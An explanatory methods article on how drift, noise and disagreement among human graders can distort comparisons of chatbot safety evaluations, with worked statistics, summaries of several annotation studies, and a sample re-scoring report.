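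### A fourfold difference made by the grader

Suppose a grader scores 100 responses from a chatbot in April and 100 from its successor in June. The two chatbots are equally safe, so in a single session the grader would fail about the same number from each. But the grader's threshold moves between the sessions as in Table C, so they fail eight of the older chatbot's responses and two of the newer one's.

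With 100 responses from each chatbot, a careful reader might still attribute the difference to chance. A larger evaluation would be more misleading. If the grader scored 500 responses from each, they would fail about 40 from one and 10 from the other, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value below 0.0001. Extra responses reduce sampling error but not drift, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a false conclusion.

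Noise is less harmful here. The grader in Table B has the same fail rate in both sessions, so neither chatbot benefits from being scored first or second. But noise does make real differences look smaller. The grader in the earlier example is right about 95% of bad responses and 95% of acceptable ones. If one chatbot violates a criterion in 10% of its responses and another in 5%, this grader will fail about 14% and 9.5%. The first chatbot's violation rate is twice the second's, but its fail rate is only about one and a half times as high. On average the safer chatbot still looks safer, whichever one the grader scores first, as long as the grader is equally noisy in both sessions.

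If the grader re-scores April's 100 responses in June and produces Table C, the evaluator can estimate how far the fail rate moved:

shift = (b − c) ÷ n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The shift is 6 percentage points and the margin is 4.7, so the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The formula is only approximate with six changed verdicts, but the grader's change could account for a small part of the gap between the chatbots or be larger than the whole gap.

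### Two panels of annotators and eight models

A published comparison of model generations has a similar weakness. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested four AI models with 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Seventeen annotators rated the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model wrote them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) then tested the four models' successors with the same prompts, and 12 annotators rated the new responses.

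The later paper doesn't report whether anyone rated responses in both phases. Probably nobody did, because one of its analyses counts 29 participants, the sum of the two panels' sizes (17 and 12). All 34,848 of the second panel's ratings are for the newer models, so that panel didn't re-rate the first phase's responses. If the second panel was stricter or more lenient than the first, the difference would look like a change in the models.

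The table gives the share of ratings that found harm, for the older model and then the newer one in each family.

| | Any harm | Mildly harmful | More than mildly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, GPT-5** | 19.2%, 26.6% | 4.0%, 13.9% | 15.2%, 12.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5** | 10.7%, 19.1% | 4.9%, 11.0% | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| **Pixtral 12B, Large** | 62.4%, 54.9% | 9.0%, 11.5% | 53.4%, 43.4% |
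| **Qwen VL Plus, Omni** | 38.6%, 33.9% | 7.8%, 7.0% | 30.9%, 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and slightly less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. For GPT, the whole increase is in the "mildly harmful" category, while more serious ratings became rarer. Annotators disagreed most often about whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful, so a small difference between the panels would affect that distinction most. In the threshold model, a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations would produce GPT's increase, and the Keele examiners drifted more than that during a single exam.

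A stricter second panel can't be the whole explanation, though. It would have raised the rates for Pixtral and Qwen too, unless those models improved by more than the study reports. It would also have raised GPT's rate for text-only prompts, but that rate fell from 30% to 26% while the rate for prompts with images rose from 9% to 27%. GPT-5 also refused far less often than GPT-4o, which gave annotators more to object to. They marked 63% of GPT-4o's responses as outright refusals, compared with less than 1% of GPT-5's.

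The study's statistical analysis allows for some annotators being stricter than others, which makes comparisons between phases much less certain. The standard error for a comparison with GPT-4o is 0.06 or 0.07 for models from the same phase, but 0.23 or 0.24 for the newer ones. These errors account for chance differences in who joined each panel, but not for anything that made a whole panel stricter, such as different training. The researchers could have measured the difference in strictness directly if the second panel had also rated a few hundred of the old responses, mixed with the new ones.

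### A high scorer and a flag with two meanings

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 chatbots the same 30 daily messages from a fictional user who slides from stress into psychosis. Four psychology students rated all 449 responses. One criterion was how far the chatbot had recognised the user's condition, from 1 (it took the user's suspicions at face value) to 4 (it consistently treated them as a clinical problem).

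Three of the four raters averaged between 2.09 and 2.21, and the fourth averaged 2.47. Every rater scored every chatbot, so the high scorer gave no chatbot an obvious advantage. The researchers also used the median of the four scores to limit that person's influence. If a lone grader's scores rose by a similar gap between one chatbot and the next, the later chatbot would gain an advantage of about a third of a point, with no other raters' scores to limit the effect.

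The raters also flagged responses that told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. One rater flagged 38% of responses and another only 6%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17. Some raters apparently counted any recommendation of treatment, while others looked for explicit advice to leave the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues replaced the flag with two narrower questions. A single adjudicator re-coded the flagged responses, and a second coder independently re-coded a random sample of 43 of them.

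| | Both yes | Only adjudicator yes | Only second coder yes | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommends professional help** | 17 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 0.68 |
| **Recommends using chatbots less or not at all** | 16 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 0.90 |

The new definitions worked much better, but in all nine disagreements the adjudicator said yes and the second coder said no. On the first question, about professional help, the adjudicator said yes to 24 of the 43 responses and the second coder to 17. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.016 for that difference, so the second coder was probably stricter. The researchers acknowledge that their published counts may be slight overestimates, but "slight" seems too weak for professional help, where the published count of 118 would fall to about 84 by the second coder's standard.

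Re-grading after a rubric change should cover every response, but here the adjudicator re-coded only the ones raters flagged in the first round, apparently about 215 of the 449. The new question about professional help is broader than the original flag, so the count may miss unflagged responses that suggested seeing a therapist.

### Grading the chatbots together

If the grader scores both chatbots' responses in one random order, drift affects both about equally. In the example, if the threshold moved halfway through the work, each chatbot would have a fail rate of about 5%. That rate combines scores from before and after the threshold moved, but it is still fair to compare the two chatbots.

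Often the newer chatbot doesn't exist yet when the grader scores the older one. The evaluator can then keep the old responses and have the grader re-score them mixed in with the new ones. The grader would now fail about two responses from each chatbot, and the evaluator would compare those figures instead of using April's 8%. The grader has to re-score old responses for every new chatbot, although a random sample may be enough.

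Random order also helps with fatigue. For *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, 16 annotators first checked the items in the same order, so any fatigue would have affected the same items every time. For the next round, the researchers built an application that gave each annotator a different order and recorded the position and time of each answer, which let them look for fatigue. A single grader can also record the position and time of each score.

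*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows what random order can and can't fix. Two annotators labelled a style of phrasing in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One annotator applied it to 5.6% of items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The jump between batches looks like drift toward strictness, although the batches contained different items.

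This annotator also labelled 80 hidden repeats and gave the same label to 67. Only two of the 13 changes involved "annoying", and both were to that label, so McNemar's exact p-value was 0.5. Eighty repeats were too few to confirm a shift that may have nearly doubled the rate of "annoying" labels. Because the items were in random order, such a shift should raise the rate for every group of papers alike. Comparisons between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves, and the same applies to comparisons between chatbots.

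Mixing has other limits. A grader may still recognise a chatbot by its style, even without seeing its name, and score it more leniently. A fair comparison within one evaluation also doesn't make its fail rates comparable with last year's.

### Anchors and adjusted fail rates

Evaluators who can't re-grade whole sets can have the grader score the same set of items, called anchors, in every session, as *Who Drifted* suggests for language model judges. They should choose the anchors before monitoring begins.

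A human grader, unlike a model, will soon recognise the same 30 responses if they see them every month, and may repeat the old verdicts, which would hide drift. Preparing several sets and using each only a few times would help. The sets also need to be large when fails are rare. Borderline anchors allow smaller sets, but an evaluator can't simply subtract the change in the anchors' fail rate from the results for ordinary responses.

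Subtracting a measured shift can work well when many people supply the judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes in which people compared two models and could answer "both are bad". That answer became significantly more common for 17 of 18 models that hadn't changed, and rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across all 18. Someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

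The researchers then estimated the monthly drift for each model, using only pairs of unchanged models that didn't include it. Subtracting this drift reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one a significant fall. The correction worked because people's standards had risen for all the models together. This is another example of drift toward strictness, which makes newer results look worse.

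With one grader, the correction is much less precise. Suppose the grader scored 1,000 responses from each chatbot and failed 80 from one and 20 from the other. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2. If the evaluator re-scores only 100 of the older responses, gets the results in Table C and subtracts the shift they show, the false gap falls to zero, but the margin of error grows to about 5 points.

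A shift measured on one chatbot may also be wrong for another. In the threshold model, the same change in threshold that lowers an 8% fail rate to 2% lowers a 5% fail rate to 1.1%. An evaluator who added 6 points to a June figure of 1.1% would get 7.1%, but the fail rate under April's standard would have been 5%. Adjustment is therefore most reasonable when the two chatbots have similar fail rates, and the evaluator should also publish the unadjusted figures.

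### Which session was right?

Correcting June's scores to match April's can make them less accurate, because the grader may have become more lenient by learning that some of the responses they used to fail were harmless. Tiredness could also make a grader more lenient and produce the same results in Table C.

Only evidence from outside the grader's scores can show which of these explanations is right. If there are no reference labels, other experts who haven't seen the grader's scores could grade the six responses whose verdicts changed, shuffled among some whose verdicts stayed the same. If the experts fail most of the six, April's scores were probably better.

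A second grader can also check for drift by scoring a random subset of both chatbots' responses in mixed order. If they find similar fail rates for the two chatbots, where the first grader found 8% and 2%, the first grader has probably drifted. But at these fail rates, a subset of 50 responses from each chatbot would contain only a few fails, too few to compare the chatbots reliably. The second grader may also apply different standards, which could explain the different result without any drift.

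Experts' standards can differ a lot. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, even though they had attended a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales.

The raters differed most on whether responses were clear about the limits of an AI. Rater A averaged 3.82 and Rater C averaged 2.13. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. If 3 were the pass mark, at least 92% of the responses would fail by Rater C's scores and almost none by Rater A's.

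Interviews explained why. Rater C gave high scores only to responses that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A rater could apply either rule consistently for years, but each of these psychiatrists rated every response only once, so we don't know whether they were consistent.

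Rater C was not the strictest on every criterion. They gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, 4.73 and 4.78, which means they saw the least harm, because the rubric defines 5 as no harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores the opposite way, as Rater C seeing the most harm. A second expert could therefore be stricter than the first on one criterion and more lenient on another.

If two outside experts disagree about the six responses in Table C, the rubric probably allows both readings, and a majority vote wouldn't change that. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start. A lone grader could likewise write down how they interpret each criterion. Readers would then know whose standard produced the fail rate, and the grader could consult the note in June.

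### A report for Table C

The evaluator should report re-scoring results separately for each criterion. The example below assumes that the grader re-scored all 100 of the older chatbot's responses, mixed with 100 from its successor. The criterion, the grader's interpretation and the dates are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| **Criterion** | The response guides a user at risk of suicide to human support |
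| **Grader's interpretation** | A hotline number passes only if the response encourages the user to call |
| **Responses re-scored** | All 100 from the older chatbot |
| **Failed both times** | 2 |
| **Fail, then pass** | 6 |
| **Pass, then fail** | 0 |
| **Passed both times** | 92 |
| **Fail rate in each session** | 8% in April, 2% in June |
| **Raw agreement** | 94% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.38 (95% interval about 0 to 0.76) |
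| **Agreement on fails** | 0.40 |
| **Direction of changes** | All six toward passing; McNemar's exact p = 0.031 |
| **Shift in the fail rate** | Down 6 points (95% interval about 1 to 11) |
| **Time between sessions** | Nine weeks |
| **Blinding** | Grader couldn't see earlier scores, chatbot names or which responses were repeats, but knew there would be some |
| **Comparison of chatbots** | 2% for each, using June's scores only |

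The four counts matter most because readers can calculate all the agreement scores and the direction test from them. The kappa interval uses the fuller formula for the standard error, but it is rough because no verdicts went from pass to fail.

The evaluator could then write that the two chatbots had the same fail rate by the grader's June standard, and that the grader had probably become more lenient since April. They shouldn't claim that the chatbots are equally safe. Each 2% fail rate comes from only two fails, so the difference between the chatbots has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.
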